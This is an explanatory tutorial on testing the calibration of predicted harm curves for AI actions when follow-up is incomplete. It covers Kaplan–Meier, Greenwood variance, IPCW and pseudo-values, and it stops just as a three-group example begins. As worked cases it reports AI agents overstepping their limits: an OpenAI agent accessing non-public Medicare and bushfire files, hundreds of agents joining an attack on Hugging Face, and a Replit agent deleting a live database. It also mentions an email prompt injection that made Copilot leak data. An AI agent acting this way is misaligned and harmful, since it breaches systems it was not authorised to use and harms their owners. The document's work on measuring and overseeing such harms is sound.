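# Testing the calibration of predicted harm curves when follow-up is incomplete

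## Predicted harm curves, right-censoring and calibration

A predicted harm curve gives the probability that a particular action by an AI system will have caused harm by each later date. The action might be a change to a company's code or a payment made on someone's behalf. People usually quote a single point from the curve, such as a 5% chance of harm within 90 days. If every action had been followed for 90 days, we could check that figure by taking the actions with a 5% prediction and seeing whether about 5% of them had led to harm. But records are rarely that complete, since some actions took place only last month and some logs stop early. How can we check the prediction when many of the actions were followed for less than 90 days?

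The methods for doing so come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. Its oldest subject is death, and John Graunt published what may be the first life table in 1662. A few decades later, Edmond Halley used another to price annuities. The event can also be a relapse, a cancelled subscription or a harm.

The question matters in practice because some researchers want to use harm probabilities to decide what an AI system may do. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) describes a filter that rejects an action if its probability of harm is too high. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a separate AI system that would estimate the probability of various harms from a candidate action, then allow or block the action according to people's tolerance for risk.

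### The record of one action

The harm time, T, runs from the moment of an action to the first harm it causes, under a definition of harm that the evaluators fixed in advance. It is infinite if the action never causes harm. The censoring time, C, runs from the same moment to the end of follow-up. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) sets out the standard model of how censored records arise. Each case has features x (here, whatever the predictor knew about the action at the start), a harm time and a censoring time. The record holds only the smaller of the two times, Y = min(T, C), and a harm indicator, Δ, which equals 1 if harm came first and 0 if follow-up ended first.

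An action that caused harm on day 12 is therefore recorded as (12, 1). If an action had caused no harm when its logs stopped on day 35, its entry is (35, 0). This entry is right-censored, meaning we know only that the harm time is later than 35 days. Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, give the medical example of a patient who is still alive when a study ends after five years, and who may die the next day or live to year 30. Strictly speaking, an action with 90 harmless days on record is also censored, at (90, 0), but this doesn't matter for a 90-day prediction because the outcome within 90 days is known.

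After censoring, the harm may still happen later, unobserved. If a rollback makes the harm impossible, statisticians call the rollback a competing event. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, list confusing competing events with censoring among the common errors in medical registries.

Most methods for censored records assume independent censoring, which means that the time to harm, T, is independent of the time follow-up ends, C, given the features X that evaluators know about an action. This assumption is most plausible when all follow-up ends on the same date. The newest actions then have the shortest records, but the assumption still holds as long as new actions are about as dangerous as old ones. Kaplan and Meier (1958), who introduced the standard estimator for such data in *Nonparametric estimation from incomplete observations*,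 made a similar assumption and added that in practice it "deserves careful scrutiny". It fails, for instance, if operators stop monitoring actions that already look safe.

### Survival curve, hazard and horizon

The survival curve of an action gives, for each time t, the probability that no harm has yet occurred:

S(t | x) = P(T > t | X = x)

The survival function starts at 1 and never rises. In studies of mortality it ends at 0, because everyone dies. For AI actions it may level off well above 0, since many actions will never harm anybody. The predicted survival curve, S(t | x), is a predictor's estimate of this function, and the predicted harm curve is 1 − S(t | x). The horizon is the fixed time at which someone checks the curve, here 90 days. The predicted risk is the value of the harm curve at the horizon, so a predicted risk of 5% means that S(90 | x) = 0.95.

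The hazard, h(t | x), is the rate at which harm arrives at time t among actions that have caused none so far. Mathematically it is the downward slope of the logarithm of the survival curve, and it determines the whole curve:

S(t | x) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u | x) du)

With a constant hazard, a 5% risk over 90 days means a hazard of about 0.057% per day. The predicted cumulative risk is then 1.7% at day 30 and 3.4% at day 60. A curve that places nearly all of the 5% risk in the first week has the same value at day 90, so checking calibration only at day 90 cannot distinguish the two curves. Anyone interested in several dates has to assess the predictions at each of them, as *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* points out.

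A predicted curve for one action can differ widely from a curve estimated from outcomes, which always describes a group. Haider and colleagues plot a group curve for 128 patients with stage-4 stomach cancer, whose median survival is 11 months. A model that used each patient's own features predicted a median survival of 20.2 months for one of them and 2.6 months for another, and both died close to the predicted time. Two accurate predictions are encouraging, but they do not confirm the probabilities. Nobody can observe an individual's survival curve, because each patient dies once and each action has at most one first harm, so probabilities have to be checked across groups of predictions.

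### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and the frequencies that occur. Write R for the predicted risk at 90 days. The predictions are calibrated if

P(T ≤ 90 | R = r) = r

for every value r that the predictor gives out. Among actions with a predicted risk of 5%, 5% cause harm within 90 days; among actions with a predicted risk of 20%, 20% do.

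Discrimination is the ability to give higher predicted risks to actions that go on to cause harm than to other actions. It is usually measured by the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for yes-or-no outcomes, and by the C-index, an extension of the AUC, for censored data. Both equal 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Halving every predicted risk changes neither measure, because the ranking stays the same, but it makes previously correct probabilities badly wrong.

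Miscalibration can change decisions that depend on a risk threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of 2 million patients. QRISK2–2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a slightly better AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2–2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Similarly, a filter that blocks AI actions above a fixed probability of harm would block too many actions if its predictor overestimates that probability, and too few if it underestimates it.

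Judging probabilities by their ranking also has a technical flaw. *The C-Index Multiverse* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026) notes that the C-index for predictions at a fixed time is not a proper scoring rule, so a predictor that reports the true probabilities is not guaranteed the best expected score.

A well-calibrated predictor is not necessarily useful. If 5% of all actions cause harm, a predictor that assigns every action a 5% probability of harm is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding which actions to block.

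Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk match the overall event rate. A predictor can meet it if its overestimates for some actions offset its underestimates for others.

Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted risks, and look for a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with the high risks too high and the low risks too low. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk in general. A group in Innsbruck tested a model for obstructive coronary artery disease on 4,888 patients and found a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04, so the model had both faults.

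Moderate calibration, the condition in the formula, requires predicted and observed risk to agree at each predicted value. Demler, Paynter and Cook (2018) place calibration plots and Hosmer–Lemeshow tests at this level in *Reclassification calibration test for censored survival data*. Both compare predicted with observed risk within groups of similar predictions. Strong calibration requires agreement at every combination of features, which Van Calster and colleagues call utopic.

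Predictions can be moderately calibrated but far from strongly calibrated. Suppose half of the actions with a predicted risk of 5% have a true risk of 1%, and the other half have a true risk of 9%. The predictions are moderately calibrated at 5% because the average true risk is 5%. An operator who could tell the two halves apart would want to treat them very differently, but comparing predicted with observed risk at 5% would not reveal the difference.

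### A thousand actions with a predicted risk of 5%

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 actions each have a predicted 5% risk of causing harm by day 90. By day 30, 20 of them have caused harm, and follow-up then ends for 200 others. Another 16 cause harm by day 60, and follow-up then ends for 264 more. Another 12 cause harm in the last 30 days.

| Period | Under observation at the start | Harms | Follow-up ends early, after these harms | Still under observation, no harm |
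|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–30 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 | 780 |
| Days 31–60 | 780 | 16 | 264 | 500 |
| Days 61–90 | 500 | 12 | 0 | 488 |

At day 90, the evaluators have 48 harms, 488 actions that finished the 90 days without harm, and 464 actions whose 90-day outcome they do not know. Gaps of this size are common, but the timing here is less favorable than in the Women's Health Study, which Demler and colleagues use as their example. In that study, follow-up ended before the 10-year horizon for 36.6% of 27,464 women, but before year 8 for only 1.4%.

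One way to calculate an observed harm rate is to count the 464 actions as harmless, since nobody saw them do any harm. That gives 48 / 1,000 = 4.8%, which appears to match the predicted 5% closely. Another is to drop them and use only the 48 + 488 = 536 actions with a known outcome. That gives 48 / 536 = 9.0%, nearly twice the prediction.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses each action for as long as someone watched it. To get through 90 days without harm, an action must get through the first 30 days, then the next 30, then the last 30. The probability of doing all of this is a product:

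S(90) = P(T > 30) × P(T > 60 | T > 30) × P(T > 90 | T > 60)

The record gives an estimate of each factor, from the actions still under observation at the start of the period. In the first period 20 of 1,000 cause harm, in the next 16 of 780, and in the last 12 of 500. So

Ŝ(90) = (1 − 20/1,000) × (1 − 16/780) × (1 − 12/500) = 0.980 × 0.9795 × 0.976 = 0.937

where the hat marks an estimate. The estimated risk is 1 − 0.937, or 6.3%.

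In general, the estimate is a product with one factor, 1 − d/n, for each time at which harm occurs, where d is the number of harms at that time and n is the number of actions under observation just before it. Grouping the harms into 30-day blocks gives the same estimate here because follow-up ends only at the close of a block. If the first 20 harms came on 20 different days, the factors would be 999/1,000, 998/999 and so on down to 980/981, and their product would still be 980/1,000. Without censoring, all the factors cancel in this way, and the estimate equals the proportion of actions without harm.

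Chen traces the product formula behind the Kaplan-Meier estimator to a 1912 paper by Böhmer. According to *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan Meier Survival Curve*, Kaplan and Meier later reached it separately as graduate students under John Tukey at Princeton, and merged their manuscripts on a journal editor's advice.

### Why 4.8% is too low and 9.0% too high

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which gives the middle figure, assumes independent censoring. If the time when follow-up ends is unrelated to the risk of harm, the 200 actions whose follow-up ended at day 30 should go on to cause harm at the same rate as the 780 that were still followed. All 1,000 actions have the same predicted risk and count as one group here, so the assumption has to hold within the group as a whole. For an action with no harm by day 30, the estimated chance of harm between then and day 90 is 1 − 0.9795 × 0.976, or 4.4%,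 which gives 8.8 expected harms among the 200. The 264 actions whose follow-up ended at day 60 have a remaining risk of 2.4%, which adds 6.3. With the 48 recorded harms, the expected total is about 63 in 1,000, which matches the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

Counting the censored actions as harmless leaves out those 15 unseen harms. The resulting estimate is too low whenever some harms would have occurred after follow-up ended, and a larger sample does not correct this because the error comes from the length of follow-up. The error also favors predictors that assign low risk, since any prediction of low risk will seem justified if follow-up is short enough.

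The effect can be large in practice. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) applied 19 techniques for predicting cardiovascular disease to the records of 3.6 million patients in England. Models that assumed censored patients were free of the disease substantially underestimated the risk. For patients with a risk of about 10% under QRISK3, a survival model that accounts for censoring, a neural network predicted risks of 2.4% to 7.2%. The C statistics did not reveal the underestimation, since they were about 0.87 across the models.

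Dropping the censored actions causes the opposite error because it removes a much larger share of harmless actions than harmful ones, leaving harmful actions overrepresented. An action that causes harm on day 10 stays in the sample if follow-up lasted at least 10 days, but a harmless action stays only if follow-up lasted all 90. In the example, the sample keeps about 76% of the expected harmful actions (48 of 63) but only 52% of the expected harmless ones (488 of 937).

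Alligon and colleagues show the same distortion in a simulation. They generated 1,000 event times with a true median of 25 and ended follow-up at random times, a setup that censors about 31% of cases on average. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the median was 25.09. When they removed the censored cases, the estimate fell to 22.06 because the remaining cases were disproportionately those with early events.

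The way an evaluator handles incomplete follow-up can change the verdict on the 5% prediction. If the evaluator treats the 536 actions with known outcomes as the whole sample, the usual 95% interval for a proportion runs from 6.5% to 11.4%, and the prediction would be rejected. If the evaluator treats all 1,000 actions as fully observed, the interval runs from 3.5% to 6.1%, which includes 5%. Neither interval accounts for the bias from incomplete follow-up, so both understate the uncertainty.

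### The margin of error

The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 6.3% is higher than 5%, but it is based on 48 harms, and chance alone could produce some gap. The Greenwood variance is the standard measure of this variation, and it follows in a few steps from the product form of the estimate.

Within one period, the observed share of harms d/n is an ordinary proportion, with variance of about (d/n)(1 − d/n)/n. Taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum. By the usual approximation for the variance of a logarithm, one divides the variance of each factor by the square of that factor, (1 − d/n)², and the result simplifies to d / (n(n − d)). The contributions of separate periods are approximately uncorrelated, so their variances add. Going back from the logarithm to Ŝ itself multiplies the sum by Ŝ²:

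Var(Ŝ) ≈ Ŝ² × Σ d / (n(n − d))

For the 1,000 actions the three terms are

- 20 / (1,000 × 980) = 0.0000204
- 16 / (780 × 764) = 0.0000268
- 12 / (500 × 488) = 0.0000492

The last period has the fewest harms but contributes about half of the sum, because only 500 actions were left by then. The sum is 0.0000964, and its square root is 0.00982. Multiplying this by 0.937 gives a standard error of 0.0092, or 0.92 percentage points. The risk is 1 minus the survival probability, so it has the same standard error. If all 1,000 actions had full follow-up and the estimated risk were the same, the standard error would have been 0.77 percentage points. The incomplete record is about as informative as a complete record of 700 actions.

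A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of 6.3%, from about 4.5% to 8.1%. The predicted 5% lies inside it, 1.4 standard errors below the estimate, so the difference is not statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

A plain interval of this kind can run below 0 or above 1 when the survival probability is extreme, so *Kaplan-Meier Survival Estimates*, a help page for the statistics package StatsDirect, recommends a logarithmic transformation. With the common log–log version, the interval here becomes 4.7% to 8.4%, which still includes 5%. The Greenwood variance also tends to be too small in small groups, by as much as 25% according to Demler and colleagues. This matters little with 48 harms in one large group, but it matters more once evaluators split the actions into many groups with a handful of harms in each.

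The interval is wide enough to include other predictions, such as an 8% risk for these actions, so we could not have rejected those from the same record either.

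## Preparing the record of actions, harms and follow-up

In the example of 1,000 actions, we knew the prediction for every action, when each harm occurred and when follow-up ended. Real logs are rarely organized this way, so evaluators have to make several decisions to convert them. They should make most of these decisions before anyone looks at the outcomes.

### Storing the predictions

The first step is to save the predicted survival curve for each action before the action runs, along with the time of saving and the predictor's version. Saving only the value at day 90 is not enough, because tests of the whole curve use its value on whatever day harm occurs.

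The timestamp protects against hindsight, because someone who recomputes the curves once the harms are known can easily choose the settings that fit them best, even without meaning to. The version matters because developers update their models, and opposite errors in two versions can cancel out in a pooled record. A version trained on the recorded harms will also look better on them than on new actions.

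Evaluators need a curve for every action the predictor scored, including the many that seem uneventful, because a log of only suspicious actions lacks the total count needed to calculate how often harm occurs. Actions that a filter blocked also stay in the record, marked as blocked because nobody can observe what they would have done.

### Unit and time zero

Each row of the record stands for one unit, which could be a tool call (a single command that an agent sends to another program), a whole task, or a deployment that lasts for months. It has to be the same unit that the prediction is about. Suppose a task consists of 100 tool calls, each with an independent 0.05% chance of causing harm. The chance that at least one of them does so is

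1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ = 4.9%

A predicted risk of 5% is then about right for the task, but 100 times too high for a single call.

Time zero is the moment the unit starts, and the predicted curve has to start then too. If an operator takes three days to approve an action, those three days do not count as harmless follow-up. A similar error arises when logging starts late. Suppose the logs of some deployments begin on day 10, and any deployment that did harm before then had already shut down. The remaining deployments should count as under observation only from day 10. Counting their first ten days as harmless would make the early risk look lower than it was.

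### Defining harm and attributing it

A definition of harm must specify which kinds of events count, how severe they must be, and which action each belongs to. The wording matters in cases like one from June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the agent accessed public and non-public files, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to be among them. OpenAI apologized for this and other unauthorized access to Australian government websites in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

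The Medicare portal incident counts as a harm if harm means unauthorized access to non-public files, but not if it means exposure of personal data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". If harm is defined by a dollar threshold, the answer might depend on whether the cost of the investigation counts.

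The definition also has to cover failed attempts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of 487 publicly disclosed incidents, counts a harm as realized only if a real party suffered a consequence. A coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in 2025, which counts as a realized harm. Researchers showed the same year that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but this does not count because nobody documented any harm to a customer.

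Evaluators should also distinguish reported harms from confirmed ones. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations about possible intrusions by its agents, but TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* notes that a notification does not necessarily mean a system was compromised. Each report therefore needs a status of unresolved, confirmed or rejected, and the people who assign it should not know the predicted risk.

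Attribution is easiest when the unit is a task, because all the steps of the task share one row. If the unit is a tool call, several calls may have contributed to the same harm. The rule then has to pick one, such as the earliest call without which the harm would not have happened, or the same harm might be recorded several times. It can also be unclear whether to attribute a harm to the agent or to a person. Kumar and colleagues marked the causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. Of the incidents in which the agent itself acted, 33% had realized harm, but this share could be anywhere from 27% to 42% depending on how one assigns the debatable records.

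### When harm occurred, was discovered and was reported

For each harm, the record needs the dates when it occurred, was discovered and was reported to the evaluators. In the Medicare case, there were long gaps between these dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Event | Date in Canberra | Days since the breach |
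|---|---|---|
| The agent opens non-public files | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security team sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister announces the breach | 24 September | 97 |

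Other accounts, such as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States. Counting from that date to the Australian date of the email gives a delay of 84 days, one day too many, so a record should keep all its times in one time zone.

If an evaluator had analyzed the data on 31 July, with follow-up running to that day, they would have recorded the Medicare action as (42, 0), meaning 42 days of follow-up without harm. The correct entry is (0, 1), because the harm occurred on the day of the action. An outside evaluator who relied on public announcements would still have had the wrong entry on 17 September, a week before the public heard of the breach. By then the action would have had a complete 90-day history showing no harm.

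The mistake is to treat "no harm reported by today" as "no harm by today". Let A be the age of an action on the day of the analysis, T its harm time, and D the delay between the harm and its entry in the evaluators' record. No harm by today means

T > A

whereas no harm reported by today means only

T + D > A

The second condition also holds for any harm that has occurred but has not yet been recorded. Right-censoring can't account for such harms, because a censored entry of (42, 0) means that no harm occurred in the first 42 days. The Kaplan–Meier estimate counts those days as harmless, so the estimated risk is too low.

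Unreported harms can change which predictions pass the test. Suppose 1,000 actions each have a true 90-day risk of 5%, all are followed for 90 days, and 50 cause harm. If 15 of those harms are still unreported, evaluators will calculate a rate of 3.5%, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 4.6%. They would reject the correct prediction of 5% and accept an incorrect prediction of 3.5%.

### Setting a data cut-off

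To allow for the delay, evaluators can end follow-up for every action at a cut-off date some time before they extract the data. A harm counts if it occurred by the cut-off and entered the record by the extraction date. Harms after the cut-off do not count, even if they are already known, because counting them would include those reported quickly and miss the rest. With a cut-off of 31 July and extraction on 5 October, evaluators correctly record the Medicare action as a harm on day 0.

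Let L be the number of days between cut-off and extraction, and G(L) the share of harms that enter the record within L days. Every harm that counts has had at least L days to be reported, so on average the record contains at least a share G(L) of them. If G(L) is 95%, a true risk of 5% would appear as 4.75% or more in a group with complete follow-up. But a longer gap leaves less data to use. With L = 120 days, an action must be 210 days old at extraction for its 90-day outcome to be complete, and an action younger than 120 days contributes nothing.

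G(L) is hard to estimate because the delays seen so far are too short on average, especially for recent harms. A harm that occurred 30 days ago, for example, can't yet appear in the record with a delay of 60 days. Evaluators can reduce this problem by saving a dated copy of the record every month and tracking how the number of harms dated to a given month, such as June, grows in later copies.

Recorded harm may also stop growing because nobody is looking for more. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review that followed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's systems had failed to detect the breach. Without the Hugging Face attack, the breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

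A second Australian case took longer to discover. The agents also accessed non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website in June, but OpenAI did not discover this until 29 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The harm therefore went unnoticed for at least 91 days, longer than the 90-day horizon. OpenAI was still working back through its records month by month at the time, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, so even longer delays may come to light.

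After discovering the New South Wales access, OpenAI alerted the state government within about 48 hours. It had taken at least 29 days to do the same for Medicare, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. An evaluator who stored only the date of the report would see one long delay in each case, and could not tell that notification had become much faster while discovery had not.

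Broader evidence on these delays is thin. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) covers 36 production failures drawn from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press, plus 14 synthetic cases excluded from its main estimates. In 19 of the 36, no monitoring alert went off, and people found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The median time to detection was 72 hours overall, ranging from 2 hours for infrastructure failures to 720 hours (30 days) for failures of the evaluation system itself.

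These figures are a poor basis for choosing L. The 30-day median comes from five cases, and Bajaj assigned the labels herself, although a second engineer independently agreed with her failure classes in a sample of 20. Undiscovered failures are missing, which makes the typical delay look too short. Failures that a team fixed within minutes are probably missing too, since they seldom reach a court or a newspaper, and their absence makes the delay look too long. An evaluator is better off measuring delays in the system under test.

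### When and why follow-up ended

An action is under observation only while someone would find out about a harm. Follow-up therefore ends on the last day covered by a search of the logs or a working monitor. On 31 July, nobody had yet searched OpenAI's June runs for this kind of intrusion, and the portal's operators had not noticed it. Under this rule, the entry for the Medicare action would have been (0, 0), which contributes no follow-up and reflects what anyone knew at the time more accurately than 42 days without harm.

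A search that finds no harm is evidence, but its value depends on how likely it was to find a harm that had occurred. Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. Evaluators need to search all actions or a random sample of them. If they search only the suspicious ones, they will add harms to the record but leave out the periods in which other actions were followed by no harm, and the estimated risk will be too high.

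The record should also state why follow-up ended. Common reasons are the data cut-off, deletion of old logs, a customer leaving, and a decision to stop monitoring. Evaluators need this information to judge whether independent censoring is plausible. Competing events, such as rollbacks, need their own code.

### Actions that share a cause

A single incident can involve hundreds of agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a record of 10,000 agent runs, an incident of that size would produce a harm rate of 7% even if no other run did any harm. If each run had its own prediction, each should keep its own row and outcome. The rows should also share an incident number, because 700 linked harms provide far less evidence about the predictor than 700 separate ones would.

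Only actions that caused harm have incident numbers, so evaluators should also record, for every action, anything known at time zero that could make outcomes correlated, such as the model version, the training run, the task and the system the agent was working on. Two agents with the same flaw and the same target are linked even if neither causes harm.

### Why incident collections do not give a harm rate

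A public collection of AI incidents would be a convenient source for the observed harm rate. Kumar and colleagues built one by searching 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, security advisories, and press and legal records. They merged duplicates among 602 candidates to get 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked them all with the existing labels visible, so there is no independent measure of agreement.

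Of the 487 records of disclosed incidents, 184 (38%) involved realized harm. This share depends mainly on how incidents come to light. Among attacks seen in the wild and failures without an attacker, 179 of 202 records involved realized harm, compared with only 5 of 285 among reported vulnerabilities and research demonstrations. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the overall share would fall even if no agent became safer.

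Calculating a harm rate requires knowing how many actions caused no harm, which the registry does not record. It lists 124 realized harms in which an agent acted. The rate would be about 0.012% if these came from a million actions, and a thousand times lower if they came from a billion. Kumar and colleagues state that failure rates cannot be estimated from their data.

The registry also undercounts harms, because it omits undisclosed incidents and gives a campaign with many victims a single record. It closed on 5 September 2026, 19 days before the Medicare breach was announced, so it leaves out that harm, which had occurred in June. Kumar and his colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. The registry still helps in drafting a harm definition because it shows what kinds of harm agents have already caused.

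### The fields of one row

The table shows two rows of a finished record. Each row covers one tool call, and all times are in Canberra time. The cut-off is 31 July 2026 and the extraction date is 5 October 2026. The first row uses the dates of the Medicare breach as an outside evaluator would have learned them, but its prediction and labels are invented. The second row is entirely invented.

| Field | Medicare action | Action without known harm |
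|---|---|---|
| Action number | 0417 | 0932 |
| Time zero | 19 June, about 04:30 | 26 June, 10:15 |
| Predicted survival at days 30, 60 and 90 (full daily curve on file) | 0.983, 0.966, 0.950 | 0.997, 0.993, 0.990 |
| Curve saved at | 19 June, 04:29 | 26 June, 10:14 |
| Predictor version | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Model version, run, task and target | M1, run 88, medical spending, statistics portal | M1, run 95, rainfall data, weather archive |
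| Harm definition | Unauthorized access to non-public files, version 1 | The same |
| Harm status | Confirmed | None found |
| Harm occurred | 19 June | – |
| Harm discovered | 12 August at the latest | – |
| Harm reported to the evaluators | 24 September | – |
| Incident number | 12 | – |
| Logs searched up to | 31 July | 31 July |
| End of follow-up and reason | 19 June, harm | 31 July, data cut-off |
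| Entry for analysis (Y, Δ) | (0, 1) | (35, 0) |

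## Plotting predicted against observed risk at a fixed horizon

A calibration plot for day 90 uses the predicted risk at day 90, the time Y and the harm indicator Δ from each row of the record. The horizontal axis shows predicted risk and the vertical axis shows observed risk, so the points for a calibrated predictor lie close to the diagonal. The predicted risks are on file, but the observed risk is harder to obtain because some 90-day outcomes are unknown.

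### The observed-to-expected ratio

Before drawing anything, it helps to compare the two averages. The observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) is

O/E = observed risk at day 90 / mean predicted risk at day 90

If the ratio of observed to predicted risk is above 1, the predictor underestimated risk on average. For the 1,000 actions with a predicted risk of 5%, the Kaplan–Meier risk is 6.3%, so the ratio is 1.26. Because the predictions are fixed numbers, dividing both ends of the 95% interval for the observed risk by 5% gives a 95% interval for the ratio, from 0.90 to 1.62.

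We can also compare counts of harms, as long as the expected count covers only the days on which each action was under observation. If the hazard is constant at 0.057% per day and harms fall evenly within each period, the 1,000 actions have about 67,700 days of follow-up between them, and the expected count is 38.6 recorded harms. The record contains 48, which is 1.24 times the expected count. The expected count depends on the whole predicted curve up to day 90, so it would change if most of the predicted risk fell in the first week.

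### Kaplan–Meier within risk groups

To see whether the error differs between low and high predictions, evaluators usually sort the actions by predicted risk and divide them into groups, often ten of equal size. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models* (Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren, 2020) describes this as what appears to be the most common approach for censored data. Each group contributes one point to the plot, with its mean predicted risk on the horizontal axis and its Kaplan–Meier risk at day 90 on the vertical axis. Evaluators should choose the group boundaries before seeing the outcomes, because otherwise they could adjust the boundaries until the predicted and observed risks agree.

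### Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting

A different way to handle censoring is to keep only the known outcomes and let each of them stand in for similar actions whose outcomes are unknown. Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting (IPCW) does this with a weight of one over the probability that an action would still be under observation at that point. Let G(t) be the probability that follow-up lasts at least until day t. The estimate is

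observed risk = (1/n) Σ Δᵢ 1{Yᵢ ≤ 90} / G(Yᵢ)

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Keogh, Diaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2025), in *The super learner for time-to-event outcomes*, use the same weights to measure prediction error. They explain that if censoring is independent, analysts can estimate G with a Kaplan–Meier curve. The two kinds of ending swap roles for this purpose, so that the end of follow-up counts as the event and harm counts as censoring.

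In the 1,000-action example, nobody's follow-up ends before the harms of the first 30 days, so those harms have a weight of 1. After them, 980 actions remain and 780 of these stay under observation, which gives

G = 780/980 = 0.796

for the next period, and a weight of 1/0.796 = 1.256. Of the 764 actions without harm at day 60, 500 stay under observation. For the last period, therefore,

G = 0.796 × 500/764 = 0.521

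and the weight is 1.920. The weighted number of harms is

20 × 1 + 16 × 1.256 + 12 × 1.920 = 63.1

or 6.3% of 1,000, the same as the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The 488 actions that finished the 90 days without harm also have a weight of 1.920, which makes them stand for 937 actions. The two weighted totals add up to 1,000, so the known outcomes now represent the whole record.

Leaving out the weights gives the naive estimate of 9.0%, and this mistake still appears in published studies. In *A Multi-Gene Signature Associated with 1-Year Survival*, Adhikari, Kallakury and colleagues (2026) developed gene panels to predict survival in early liver cancer. For their calibration curves, they divided patients into five groups by predicted survival and excluded anyone whose follow-up ended before the prediction horizon "to ensure accuracy of the results". This makes the observed death rate too high. They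 used censoring weights in the same study for a version of the C-index, and those weights would also have corrected the calibration curves if censoring was independent.

IPCW is flexible because G can depend on what evaluators know about each action. If one customer keeps logs for 30 days and another for a year, harms at the first customer late in the 90-day window should get larger weights. But the method becomes unstable when few actions have long follow-up. If only 2% of actions stayed under observation until day 80, a single harm observed on that day would count as 50.

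### Pseudo-values

Jackknife pseudo-values replace each action's partly known outcome with a number. To calculate them, analysts estimate the risk from all n actions, then leave out one action and estimate it again:

pseudo-value of action i = n × (risk from all actions) − (n − 1) × (risk without action i)

Booth, Mozumder and colleagues (2023) use this formula in *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models*. Without censoring, the risk is a plain proportion and the formula returns 1 for an action that caused harm by day 90 and 0 for one that did not. With censoring, it shows how much each action moves the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For example, leaving out one action that caused harm on day 10 lowers the estimated risk from 6.3140% to 6.2202%. Its pseudo-value is

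1,000 × 0.063140 − 999 × 0.062202 = 1.000

The same calculation for every kind of action in the example gives the following values.

| What the record shows | Actions | IPCW weight | Pseudo-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in days 1–30 | 20 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Harm in days 31–60 | 16 | 1.256 | 1.245 |
| Harm in days 61–90 | 12 | 1.920 | 1.894 |
| Follow-up ended at day 30 | 200 | 0 | 0.044 |
| Follow-up ended at day 60 | 264 | 0 | 0.019 |
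| No harm in 90 days | 488 | 1.920 | −0.027 |

Some pseudo-values lie above 1 or below 0, so they are not probabilities for individual actions. Their average is again 6.3%. Unlike IPCW, the method gives each censored action its own value. An action whose follow-up ended at day 30 gets 0.044, the estimated risk of harm over its remaining 60 days.

All three methods give the same answer for a single group, so the choice between them depends on how the estimates will be used. Kaplan–Meier suits a plot with a few groups. IPCW suits regressions and error measures that can take weights. Pseudo-values suit analyses that need one number per action, such as fitting a smooth curve through a scatter of points.

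### A plot with three groups

Suppose a larger record contains the 1,000 actions with a predicted risk of 5%, another 1,000 with a mean predicted risk of 2%, and a further 1,000 with a mean predicted risk of 12%. The Kaplan–Meier estimates are as follows.

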